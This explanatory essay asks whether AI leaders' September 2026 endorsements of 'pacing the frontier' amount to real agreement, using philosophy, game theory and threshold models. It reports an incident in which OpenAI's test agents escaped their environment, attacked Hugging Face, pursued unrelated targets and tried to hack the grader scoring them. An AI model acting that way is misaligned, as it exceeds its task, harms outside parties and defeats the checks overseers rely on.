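# Do leading AI developers agree on pacing AI progress? How to tell agreement from similar words

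## What are AI developers being asked to agree about?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking his industry to slow down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, adding that progress would still seem fast. The leaders of Anthropic's main competitors responded the same day, according to the Axios article *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details still needed work.

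Much of the press quickly treated this as agreement. Murphy (2026) published *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* before Hassabis had posted anything. The next day's coverage included The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on 'reckless'* (2026). On Monday, Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described a rare moment of accord among the major labs but noted that other forces were still pushing the opposite way. By 16 September, two Associated Press reporters wrote of a "consensus" in a story ABC News ran as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Berkowitz was more guarded. His article opened with four companies that "rarely agree on anything" endorsing a slower pace, but further down he wondered whether they agreed on what "slow" means.

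### The companies and their leaders

All four companies build large general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini and SpaceXAI makes Grok. Their leaders know one another well. Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and later fell out, and Amodei left OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic is also a major customer for Musk's data center capacity, as Berkowitz (2026) mentioned in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

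Names and titles changed during 2026, so articles published only a few months apart can seem to describe different people and firms. Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, stepped down as chief executive on 5 August, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the lab as senior vice president, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Hassabis was therefore no longer running Google DeepMind when he endorsed Amodei's essay five weeks later.

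Musk's AI company has had three names in a year. It was called xAI when it merged with his rocket company SpaceX, and became SpaceXAI five months later, in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). On 4 October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI because President Donald Trump wanted people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The new name was on the company's website by 22 October, when it published *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (SpaceXSI, 2026). The company was still called SpaceXAI during the September events. Altman was still OpenAI's chief executive on 1 December, according to Moore (2026) in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*.

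### Capability, the frontier and recursive self-improvement

A model's capability is what it can do when someone sets it a task, such as writing a program or finding a security flaw in one. Capabilities have grown fast. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, but now write most of the code that the big AI developers produce. Capability is separate from alignment, which is how far a system pursues the aims its developers intended. Bad aims that do little harm in a weak model may do a great deal in a stronger one. Much of the case for slowing down rests on the worry that capability is growing faster than anyone's ability to ensure alignment.

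A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023 but is far behind the frontier now. To "pace the frontier", a phrase Altman adopted from Amodei, is to slow improvement in the best models without stopping it. A pause halts some kind of training, research or release, either for a set time or until some condition is met.

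Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. Models write code and run experiments for their developer, which speeds up its research. The next model arrives sooner and does more of this work, which speeds up research on the model after that. People then have less and less time to test and understand each model before the next one arrives, though they may need as long as before. AI may also speed up safety work, and whether it will do so enough is part of the dispute.

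"Recursive self-improvement" has a looser and a stricter sense. Amodei uses it to mean "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", which he reports is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. The Associated Press reporters in the ABC News story reserve it for models that can develop improved versions of themselves on their own. An industry could be doing a lot of the first without being close to the second. On 29 September, Altman said that OpenAI now had an "AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *'We now have an AI research intern'*). That fits the looser sense better, since interns work under supervision. A rule against recursive self-improvement would forbid very different things depending on which sense its drafters meant.

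### Why pace became urgent in the summer of 2026

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One is that AI began to advance drastically faster around the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. The other is an incident at OpenAI.

In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged the attack that month (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). On 26 August it published a technical account, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

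Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that in a similar event within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. This forecast explains why he wrote in terms of months, but a reader can accept everything in the technical reports without accepting the forecast.

The companies were also under political pressure. Days before the essay, researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). By Berkowitz's count, the US midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were pressing the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly showing restraint might be the industry's only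 way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. This gives each company a motive to sound willing to agree, whatever it intends to do.

### Four things that "slowing down" can mean

A person who wants AI to slow down may mean stopping training, slowing research, delaying release, or building the ability to slow down later. A company can do one of these without doing the others.

To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it on thousands of chips until it performs well. Stopping training is the most drastic of the four actions and the easiest to describe. A stop can cover all training or only the largest runs, and it needs either an end date or a condition for starting again. Senator Bernie Sanders has been pushing for a government-imposed pause. Amodei rules out a stop in his own proposal, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

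Slowing research means training continues, but each generation of models improves on the last by less or takes longer to arrive. A company might give fewer chips to the teams that work on new capabilities, or wait between large training runs. It is hard to decide what counts as slow, because the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose AI tools would let a company work three times as fast as it did a year ago, and its managers hold it to twice as fast. The company is then a third slower than it could be, but still twice as fast as last year. Two executives could both promise to "slow down" with different baselines in mind, and outsiders would struggle to tell, because they see finished models and very little of the research behind them.

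Delaying release means keeping a finished or nearly finished model from customers for a while. It is easily confused with slowing research, as two accounts of OpenAI's Astra model show. Berkowitz wrote on 12 September that OpenAI had said in August that it would slow Astra's *development* because of cybersecurity concerns. Gibson wrote two days later that the company had delayed Astra's *launch* the week before to strengthen its safeguards. The accounts differ on both the date and what OpenAI did. A company that delays a launch can still use the model internally, including to build its successor, so its research may not slow at all. A later launch also doesn't protect anyone from an accident inside the company, such as when models that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face.

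Building the means to slow down later includes inspection, legal powers and agreements between companies or governments. The clearest example is Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outside testers with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic has committed to admitting them, and Altman has said OpenAI will too. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called the same day for a national law requiring tests of frontier models, with a power to block those that prove unsafe. Agreements between rival companies to limit what they produce may also break competition law.

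None of these measures has to slow research when it begins. A company could give evaluators access and start its largest training run the next day. But a company that cannot check what its rivals are doing has good reason not to slow down alone, and inspection may make the other three actions possible. Support for evaluators alone therefore doesn't show whether someone is serious about slowing down or would be content to have the means to do so and never use them.

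### Two texts from 2023

The argument over pace began before the summer of 2026. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs would not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs were to develop shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts. The signatories said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

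More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Musk. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign, and none of their companies stopped training. Berkowitz's remark that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown needs qualifying, because Musk signed the best-known call for a slowdown, though it came more from researchers and public figures than from the industry. He announced xAI less than four months later.

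Amodei still thinks that the idea made little sense in 2023. He argues that nobody could have used the extra time well, because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The signatories did plan to use the six months for shared protocols and audits, so the disagreement is about whether that work would have been worth much before there were dangerous models to test it on. Amodei's present support for pacing doesn't show whether he was right not to sign the letter or has come round three years late.

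The second text is a single 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. It states that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field.

The sentence ranks a problem and proposes no action. A signatory could favour a pause or a licensing law, or believe that the safest course was for careful companies to reach powerful AI first, without contradicting it. The pause letter specified an action, a minimum length and a threshold, and the heads of the three companies that would have had to comply did not sign it. Two texts are too few to establish a rule, and the letter's critics had reasons besides self-interest, but the contrast is a reason to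 consider how much a text would require of its supporters when counting signatures or social media endorsements. Employees of AI companies published a joint statement in July 2026, and Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies followed in September.

Anyone who reads those replies as agreement may mean that the heads of the frontier developers now favour the same actions in the same circumstances, or that their positions are closer together than they used to be. Either claim can be true without the other. Leaders who shared a view in 2023 and still share it agree without having moved closer, while leaders who began far apart may have moved much closer and still want different things.

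## When do two statements agree, and when do they only sound alike?

Speakers are in *substantive agreement* when they favour the same action in the same circumstances, even if their words or reasons differ. *Rhetorical overlap* is the use of the same or similar words by speakers who may want different things done. A headline about a shared phrase shows only rhetorical overlap. Finding out whether the speakers also agree in substance takes a method, and philosophers have one for the opposite problem, in which people seem to disagree but don't.

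### Taking the contested word away

In a verbal dispute, both sides agree about the facts and differ only over the language for describing them. *Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2011), takes its first example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north of the squirrel, then to the east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole way. Both sides agree about where the man and the squirrel went, so once they separate the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

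James offered definitions, but people often can't define the words they argue over. Chalmers therefore suggests the method of elimination, which doesn't depend on definitions. The parties stop using the contested word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about the world, and if they can't find one, it was probably about what the word means.

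If two people who are arguing over whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", they will probably agree on Pluto's size and orbit, and the argument ends. Two people might also argue over whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens. If they stop using the words "free will", they may still disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible for an act that earlier causes fixed. Another pair might find no such disagreement, so the same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between some people and a real one between others. For questions of the form "What is freedom?", Chalmers has a shortcut called the subscript gambit, which gives each side's meaning its own label. "Freedom-1" might be the ability to do what one wants, and "freedom-2" the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. The two sides then ask whether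 they disagree about freedom-1 or freedom-2.

Chalmers notes that agreement can be merely verbal too, when two people seem to agree on a sentence only because they understand a key word in it differently. His method needs little change to deal with this. Suppose two executives both say "we should pace the frontier", and we ask them to restate it without "pace" or synonyms like "slow" and "brake", which would bring the problem back. One might say that every developer should give fewer chips to capability research than it could. The other might say that no developer should sell a model until outsiders have tested it. If each also accepts the other's statement, they agree on more than the word, but if neither does, their agreement was merely verbal. Often each will accept some of what the other wants, and then the agreement is partly verbal.

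The words that replace a banned term may need to be banned too. Amodei writes that pacing means ensuring companies take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", with outside evaluators to confirm it. One executive may think a month is adequate and another may think two years is, so the next word to ban is "adequate". Chalmers expects people to repeat the method like this. He also calls it a heuristic, not a mechanical procedure, and it can fail when a language has no other words for stating the issue. That is a serious worry for a word like "good" but hardly for "pace", because people can talk about chips, months and models instead.

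A bigger difficulty is that there may be no way to question the speakers. Unlike people in a dispute, people who seem to agree have no reason to press each other for answers and may prefer not to. An analyst of public statements has to replace the banned word with whatever else the speaker has said. For Musk's "Dario is right", the only replacement available is Amodei's own words, and Musk may have meant to endorse the whole essay or only its general drift. If a speaker has said nothing more, the result of the test is "unknown", and recording it as agreement would be a mistake.

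The meaning of "pacing" remains unsettled. On 2 December, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was still asking what it means to pace the frontier (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). He was reviewing a follow-up essay in which Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Mowshowitz's headings list a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pacing the frontier as two separate principles. In September, according to ABC News, such a speed limit was one of the international agreements in Amodei's plan for slowing down. Someone who agreed to "pacing" in September may therefore have had different measures in mind from someone who agrees to it now.

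The meaning of a word can still matter in its own right, and Chalmers gives laws, contracts and promises as examples. If Congress told developers to "pace" their research, courts would have to decide what counts as pacing, and their ruling could have serious consequences for companies. Calling something merely verbal is also a strong claim. Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal implies that the parties should declare the matter closed. If an agreement is merely verbal, the parties never agreed at all, and a vague phrase alone isn't enough to show that.

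### The same action for different reasons

The method of elimination shows what each speaker wants done but not why, which may look like a defect. If one executive wants to slow down for fear of human extinction and another for fear of lawsuits, do they agree?

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling fundamental principles. When they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, judges with quite different theories of what free speech is for can agree that the police may not confiscate a certain leaflet. Sunstein sees this as an important source of social stability and a way for people who differ deeply to show each other respect.

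People can also agree on an abstraction and leave the particulars open. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives "freedom of speech" and "equality under the law" as examples, and considers such agreements crucial to writing constitutions. They let people found a state before working out what equality requires, but they don't settle particular cases, such as whether the law protects a given leaflet.

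"We must pace the frontier" is an abstraction of this sort. ABC News describes Amodei's first proposal as a promise to give outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, which is a particular practice. Two companies could keep that promise while disagreeing about why it matters, or even about how dangerous AI is. A shared promise like this is better evidence that developers favour the same actions than a shared statement about pacing the frontier.

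Agreement without shared reasons may not last, however. John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asked how a democracy can stay united when its citizens hold irreconcilable religious and moral views. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports the same political principles for its own reasons. In his main example, one group supports basic liberties because its religious faith leads it to toleration, another because it holds a liberal moral philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and a third because it finds the political values sufficient in themselves, without any wider doctrine.

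Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that holds only while it suits everyone. His example is a treaty between two states with opposing aims. Each keeps to the treaty because breaking it would be against its own interests, and each is ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change. While everyone complies, an outsider can't tell this kind of treaty from a consensus. Rawls's test is whether each group would still support the arrangement if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed, because both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy, and either would have dropped toleration if it became dominant.

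The same question applies to companies in a race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine. Following Rawls, we can ask whether Anthropic would want the same slowdown if it were in third place, and whether a company now in third place would still want it after taking the lead. We can't tell from statements made on a single weekend, but a change in the ranking would provide evidence.

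Only the test from Rawls's theory applies here. He reserves the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement on moral principles, held on moral grounds, and he would call most bargains between companies a *modus vivendi*. Such bargains can still work, as many treaties do. The test is useful even to someone who cares only about actions, because each party's reasons affect what it will do when circumstances change.

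### One phrase for different aims

Sunstein's judges agree on what to do but not on why, while people who endorse the same vague phrase may not even agree on what to do. In a 1984 *Communication Monographs* article, Eric Eisenberg argued that such vagueness is often useful. He said that people in organizations have several goals at once, often conflicting ones, and that they can communicate effectively without always being as clear as possible. He was responding to his field, organizational communication, where most teachers and researchers encouraged people to be clear.

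He called this strategic ambiguity and considered it essential to organizing. It promotes what he called "unified diversity", in which people with different aims can support the same statement without giving up those aims. It makes change easier, because people can reinterpret a loosely worded goal without having to retract it. It also protects people who already have status, because it reinforces listeners' existing impressions of the speaker. Listeners who trust an executive interpret a vague statement generously, while those who don't will suspect the worst.

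Later writers disagree about whether ambiguity helps. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) describe one line of research in which ambiguity is an obstacle to collective action, because people bring varying and often unstated aims to joint work, and another in which ambiguity about goals is a resource. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018), a study of writing at a cooperative, found both effects in the same organization. Vague job descriptions made key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis, but vague bylaws let the members reinterpret their goals and make the changes they needed to become solvent.

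One cooperative is thin evidence about an industry, but the contrast makes sense. A statement of purpose can stay vague for some time without doing harm, while a vague statement of who must do what causes trouble as soon as someone has to act on it. "We need to pace the frontier" could serve as a purpose for months. A commitment to slow down is more like a statement of who must do what, so vagueness would cause problems sooner.

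So the shared phrase may have been useful in September even if the speakers meant different things by it. A detailed text might have got no endorsements, and rivals who have publicly backed the same goal have a reason to keep talking. We can't tell from the phrase alone whether it is a first step towards a detailed agreement or a substitute for one, or whether its vagueness was deliberate. Eisenberg's word "strategic" implies that it was, but a post written within hours of a long essay may be vague because its author hadn't worked out the details.

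### A position as a function

Reasons matter because they affect what people would do in other circumstances, and a vague phrase causes trouble because it leaves those circumstances out. This suggests treating a position as a rule that gives the action a person favours in each circumstance, rather than as a yes or a no. "We should pace" becomes such a rule only when the speaker adds when and how, as in "Slow down if a model fails a safety test, and otherwise carry on."

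Agreement between two people is then the share of relevant circumstances in which their functions give the same action. If p and q are the two functions, and S is a list of scenarios, then

agreement = (number of scenarios s in S for which p(s) = q(s)) ÷ (number of scenarios in S).

Two AI developers can use the same words and mean different things. In an invented example, Marsh and Lund each run an AI company, and each sincerely says, "We should pace." Marsh thinks progress is already too fast and would slow her company's research whatever anyone else did. Lund would slow his only if tests found dangerous behaviour in his newest model and his rivals were going to slow too. The test result and the rivals' plans together give four possible scenarios.

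| Scenario | Marsh | Lund | Same action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests find danger, rivals will slow | Slow | Slow | Yes |
| Tests find danger, rivals won't slow | Slow | Carry on | No |
| Tests find no danger, rivals will slow | Slow | Carry on | No |
| Tests find no danger, rivals won't slow | Slow | Carry on | No |

They match in one scenario of four, a score of 25%. In the first scenario, both companies slow down and observers see perfect agreement. In the other three, only Marsh slows down, and observers may accuse Lund of breaking his word even though he is doing what he always favoured. Two leaders could also score 100% while using different words. One might call for "a moratorium on unsafe systems" and the other for "responsible scaling", with both meaning that a company should stop training when a model fails a test.

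Real speakers rarely cover every scenario, so their scores will usually be ranges. Suppose an interviewer has asked Lund only about the first scenario. He matches Marsh on that one, and his answers to the other three are unknown, so their score is between 25% and 100%. If he then says he wouldn't slow down without his rivals even if tests found danger, the top of the range falls to 75%. Someone who has only ever said "we should pace" could score anywhere from 0% to 100%, so a single figure for that person would be a guess.

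### Who chooses the scenarios?

One objection is that whoever writes the list of scenarios controls the score. Suppose an analyst divides "tests find danger" into three kinds: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and deceiving the developer. The four scenarios become eight, and Marsh and Lund match in three of them. Their score rises from 25% to 37.5%, though neither has changed their mind. The analyst could raise it further by adding scenarios in which almost anyone would slow down, such as a court order to do so.

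Weights raise the same problem. Counting every scenario equally is already a choice, and an odd one if some are far more likely than others. A weighted score gives each scenario a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and sums the weights of the scenarios where the two functions match. Marsh and Lund are in 70% agreement if the first scenario gets a weight of 0.7, but 5% if it gets 0.05.

The objection is right that the number depends on the weights, but some comparisons don't. Suppose a third leader, Ortiz, would slow whenever tests found danger, whatever her rivals did. Ortiz matches Marsh in both scenarios where tests find danger, while Lund matches Marsh in only one. Since Ortiz matches Marsh everywhere Lund does and in one more scenario, no set of weights can make Lund closer to Marsh than Ortiz is.

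Whether Ortiz is closer to Marsh or to Lund depends on how much weight each scenario gets. She matches Marsh in two of the four scenarios and Lund in three, so with equal weights she is closer to Lund. But she and Lund disagree when tests find danger and rivals won't slow, which may be the most important case. If that scenario has more than the combined weight of the two in which tests find nothing, she is closer to Marsh. An analyst who reports that Ortiz and Lund "mostly agree" is therefore judging, perhaps without noticing, which situations matter.

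It helps to fix the list of scenarios before reading the statements, to publish the table along with any score, and to say which findings would hold under different weights. The right weights depend on the purpose of the comparison. An official who wants to predict the next six months should weight scenarios by how likely they are, while one preparing for a disaster should give more weight to unlikely cases with high stakes. Real leaders leave most scenarios open, so the table is nearly always more informative than the score for comparing them.

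### Seven points of comparison

Leaders give speeches and post on social media, and readers have to piece together from these what each leader would do and when. The seven questions in the table cover most of what a position on pacing has to specify. The two right-hand columns show how two people who both "support pacing" might answer them.

| Point of comparison | One supporter | Another supporter |
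|---|---|---|
| What slows? | Research on new capabilities | Release to customers |
| By how much? | To half of last year's rate | To slightly below the fastest possible rate |
| What triggers it? | The present speed of progress | A failed safety test |
| Who else must act? | Nobody | Every frontier developer, including those in China |
| Who decides? | The company | A government agency |
| How do others check? | They read the company's reports | Embedded evaluators inspect the training |
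| What ends it? | A date | Proof that safeguards work |

What slows and by how much are details of the action. The trigger, the other parties who must act and the end point are details of the circumstances in which it applies. Statements of support tend to give more detail about the action than the circumstances, which is easy to miss when two actions look alike. Amodei's three steps, for instance, differ mainly in who else must act. Anthropic is taking the first alone, the second requires the rest of the industry, and the third requires other governments. Someone who endorses "the plan" may mean any one of these steps.

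Two people can accept the same rule and still disagree about who should apply it. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but his main objection was over who should do the pacing, and whether the industry should police itself at all. A reader who noted only that both want AI to slow down would count them as agreeing and miss the main point of Karpf's article.

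The question about checking draws on another of Rawls's arguments. He held that people who share principles of justice also need shared rules for assessing evidence. Without them, they have no agreed way to tell whether anyone is meeting the principles, and their agreement is "not an effective agreement at all". For example, two companies might both promise to slow down when a model becomes dangerous. If each uses its own tests and keeps the results private, they can disagree about whether a model has become dangerous, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

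Any real leader will have left many of the seven questions unanswered. A missing answer is itself a finding, and filling it in with what a colleague or rival has said would suggest agreement where there may be none. The answers are also related. For example, a leader who wants a government agency to decide has probably also accepted that nothing will happen until a law passes.

### When everyone is waiting for someone else

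Of the seven questions, the one about who else must act is the hardest, because one person's answer may depend on other people's. The Associated Press reporters wrote in the ABC News story that the leading companies could, in theory, slow down at any time. But a company that slows down alone can lose ground to its rivals, so the industry's proposals rely on cooperation and, to some extent, on regulation. Many statements of support for pacing are therefore conditional commitments, promises to act only if something else happens, such as rivals doing the same.

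Game theorists call one version of this situation an assurance game. Suppose two firms must each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow, each gets a benefit worth 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one slows, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each firm does better by slowing if the other slows (4 rather than 3) and by racing if the other races (2 rather than 0). Slowing together and racing together are therefore both stable, and both firms prefer slowing together. They may still race, because each is afraid of being the only one to slow.

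Whether a firm slows depends on how confident it is that the other firm will slow too. If it puts that probability at p, slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing is the better choice when p is above two-thirds. A firm that is 60% confident will therefore race and one that is 70% confident will slow, even though both want the same thing. In such a case, outside evaluators could change what a firm does without changing what it wants, by making it more confident that its rival will slow.

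If racing while the other slows is worth 5 instead of 3, each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A firm in either game can say "we'll slow if they will", but a listener can rely on it only in the assurance game, because in the prisoner's dilemma the firm would have a reason to break its word as soon as the other slowed.

With more than two firms, it also matters how many others each one is waiting for. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), studies decisions where the benefits and drawbacks of acting depend on how many others act. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on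 up to 99. The first breaks a window, which brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 have joined.

Granovetter then replaces one person, whose threshold is 1, with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join after seeing only one rioter, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, though the two crowds are almost identical. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". He adds that his approach may be especially useful where most people lean strongly towards an action but nobody takes it.

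The model needs only one equation, r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by time t and F gives the share whose threshold is at or below a given level. If 60% have acted so far, the share that will have acted by the next period is the share whose threshold is 60% or less. The process stops when this share no longer changes from one period to the next. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from a group's average level of interest to how that interest is distributed. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Thomas Schelling, working on similar models at about the same time, found that a group may have several stable outcomes. His approach covers cases such as applause, jaywalking and bank runs.

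Suppose a market has four frontier developers. The first will slow down once one other firm has, the second once two others have, and the third once all three others have. The fourth has no plans to slow down. The heads of the first three all say, truthfully, that they support slowing down, but none of their firms does, because each is waiting for others to go first.

We can score these three positions across four scenarios, in which none, one, two or three of the other firms have slowed. The first and second firms match in three scenarios, as do the second and third, while the first and third match in two. These scores are much higher than Marsh and Lund's, yet no firm slows. In the present scenario, where no other firm has slowed, all three agree on carrying on. Inaction is therefore weak evidence that leaders disagree, and a high score does not predict that they will act.

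The outcome depends heavily on which firm changes its mind. If the first firm decides to slow without waiting, it slows alone, because the second needs two others to slow and sees only one. If the fourth firm slows instead, the first follows, then the second, then the third. A joint pledge could also work if the fourth firm were willing to slow once the other three had. All four would otherwise be waiting for one another, but if they all signed a pledge to slow on the same day, every firm's condition would be met at once. A pledge signed by only the first three would fail, because the third firm needs three others to slow and would see only two.

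Granovetter's model counts every participant equally, but an AI company may care about one rival far more than the rest. The model also assumes that action is visible, as a broken window is. A firm can't easily see whether its competitors have slowed their research, so its threshold may be met without its knowing. Announcing a threshold also requires nothing of a firm until others have acted. In a market of four, if one firm says it will slow only after the other three, nobody can tell whether it means it until those three have slowed.

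## What does Anthropic's chief executive mean by pacing?

Altman, Musk and Hassabis were all replying to a text by Amodei. He has since outlined a federal law, and no other head of a frontier developer has described a slowdown in as much detail. His position is therefore the one to compare the others with, though it changed during 2026 and parts of it are still vague.

### The September plan

Amodei gives two reasons for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the faster progress driven by recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. The agents' behaviour alarmed him more than the damage. They went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He writes that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer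 should act as if this one had happened to it. His two reasons depend on each other, because faster progress would soon make agents like these more dangerous.

Amodei would use the time gained from a slowdown for alignment research, because he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when they don't. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants the public to have more time to decide how society should use the technology.

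Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. One is to use embedded evaluators, who would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Amodei called on governments to make other frontier developers do the same. He describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

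Another step is coordination among democracies, in which companies in those countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination raise legal problems and need government support. The word "unchecked" is a good candidate for Chalmers's method of elimination. It might mean progress that outside evaluators haven't examined, so a company that passed every inspection could go as fast as it liked. It might also mean unrestrained progress, in which case the limit would apply to everyone.

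The remaining step is global coordination, in which the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. In his November summary of the plan, Amodei describes this as working with China on AI safety while keeping export controls, so the United States would be asking China to cooperate while trying to hold it back. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but in *The Race to What?* (2026) he finds Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination.

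Anthropic's unconditional promise in September thus covered inspection, which does not by itself slow AI development. Any limits on speed depended on other companies and governments. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, wrote that a lab had committed to unilateral measures for the first time, but called the measures modest.

Karpf doubted that even the inspection would work. Amodei had cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and Karpf replied that banks admit supervisors only because the government makes them. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that if they earned far less than the engineers beside them, they would apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earned as much, the money would come from people with a stake in the company. He compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's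 relationship with Enron, and concluded that Amodei wanted the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. That conclusion was already a little unfair in September, since Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators elsewhere, and it became harder to defend once he published the sequel.

### Five principles for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) came out on 30 November, after elections that gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported it as a warning against trusting big tech to regulate itself. Amodei's five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

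The rules on risk assessment would require a company to examine alignment, monitoring and security risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, explains that the rules cover unreleased models because these can go wrong or be stolen as easily as released ones. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would then test frontier models. The government could stop a company from releasing a model commercially, training it or using it internally, provided it followed a set procedure designed to prevent arbitrary decisions. All frontier developers would have to have embedded evaluators, which addresses Karpf's point about banks, though a statute would still have to settle who pays the evaluators.

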